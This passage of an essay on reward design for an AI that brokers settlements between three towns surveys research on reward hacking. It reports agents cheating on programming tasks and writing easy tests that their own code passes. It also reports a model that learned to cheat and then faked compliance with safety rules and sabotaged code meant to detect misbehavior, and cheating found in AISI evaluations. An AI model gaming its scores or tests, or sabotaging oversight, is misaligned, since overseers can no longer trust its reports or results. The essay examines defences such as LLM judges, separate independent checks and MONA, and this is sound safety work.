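Some of the checks can be automated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating by AI agents on programming tasks. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agents added very little. Such a judge could read every notice and bill in a settlement at little cost. A person would still need to decide ambiguous cases, such as a safety review that happens to delay one town's exit.

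Delaying the reward allows time to discover slow-acting tricks. The authority could withhold the AI's points for two or three years after the scoring period and cancel them if an obstacle turns up. However, delay weakens the incentive. If an operator values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, a point that arrives in ten years is worth only 0.35, so the reward has to be nearly three times as large to have the same effect. The method suits a company that runs the AI and will still exist in ten years, but not the training of the AI itself, which needs rewards sooner.

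### Reward, evaluation or approval

The authority can use the score in training, use it only to evaluate the AI afterward, or replace it with human judgment of each step. Training puts the most pressure on the score. No developer can wait ten years for a result, so the training reward would have to come from simulated settlements. The AI could learn to exploit these, just as it could exploit a simulated council.

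An authority that trains an AI on an exploitable persistence metric could also make the AI less trustworthy at tasks unrelated to settlements. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake compliance with safety rules and sabotage code meant to detect misbehavior. Strict warnings against cheating during training made the faking and sabotage worse. Telling the model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced them, perhaps because the model then no longer associated cheating with breaking rules in general.

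Using the score only for evaluation removes the direct training pressure to game it, but not every incentive. A model may have learned from earlier training on other tasks to look for loopholes. NIST, the US standards agency, raises this possibility in its guidance for evaluators. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

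The authority can also bring back optimization pressure without training anything, if it asks for a thousand drafts of a settlement and signs the one with the highest predicted score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, optimizing a proxy harder either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single turning point and then hurts. Picking the best of ten drafts may therefore be wiser than picking the best of a thousand, although the authority could find the turning point only by checking some of the drafts independently.

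Those independent checks should stay separate from the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting the proxy score and independently assessed performance side by side, and treats a rise in the proxy score alongside a fall in assessed performance as a signal of overoptimization. The difference between the two is harder to interpret because it changes with the proxy's units. An authority could publish each settlement's score next to the result of a confidential survey of residents that never enters the AI's reward. If scores rose for three years while residents grew less willing to sign again, the authority would know to stop using the score, even if it didn't yet know how the AI was gaming it.

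Another approach drops the long-run score and has a person approve each step. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a version of this in 2025 called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. The AI learns only from the immediate reward for its current step. That reward includes a person's judgment of how useful the step will be in the long run, so the AI can still contribute to long plans, but only if each step looks good to the person. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its program would pass, but MONA training did not, because making the second step easier didn't increase the model's reward for the first.

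For the three towns, an official would approve or reject each clause, letter and amendment before seeing how long the settlement lasts. An AI trained this way would gain nothing from a harmless-looking clause that blocks exits in year 9, because it would never receive the points for year 9. Like the myopic AI described earlier, it could still gain from deception that works immediately. It would also never learn from experience that an unusual clause works better than the official expects. The official must also avoid approving whatever kept earlier settlements going longest, because that would reintroduce the duration score through human judgment.

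An authority could combine the three uses by training the AI on approval, scoring finished settlements with the gated average, and showing the scores to the towns and the public without using them in training. It would lose some of the skill that an AI might acquire by optimizing over decades. That loss seems acceptable for an institution that people are supposed to be able to leave, at least while the best available models still cheat in a measurable share of tests.
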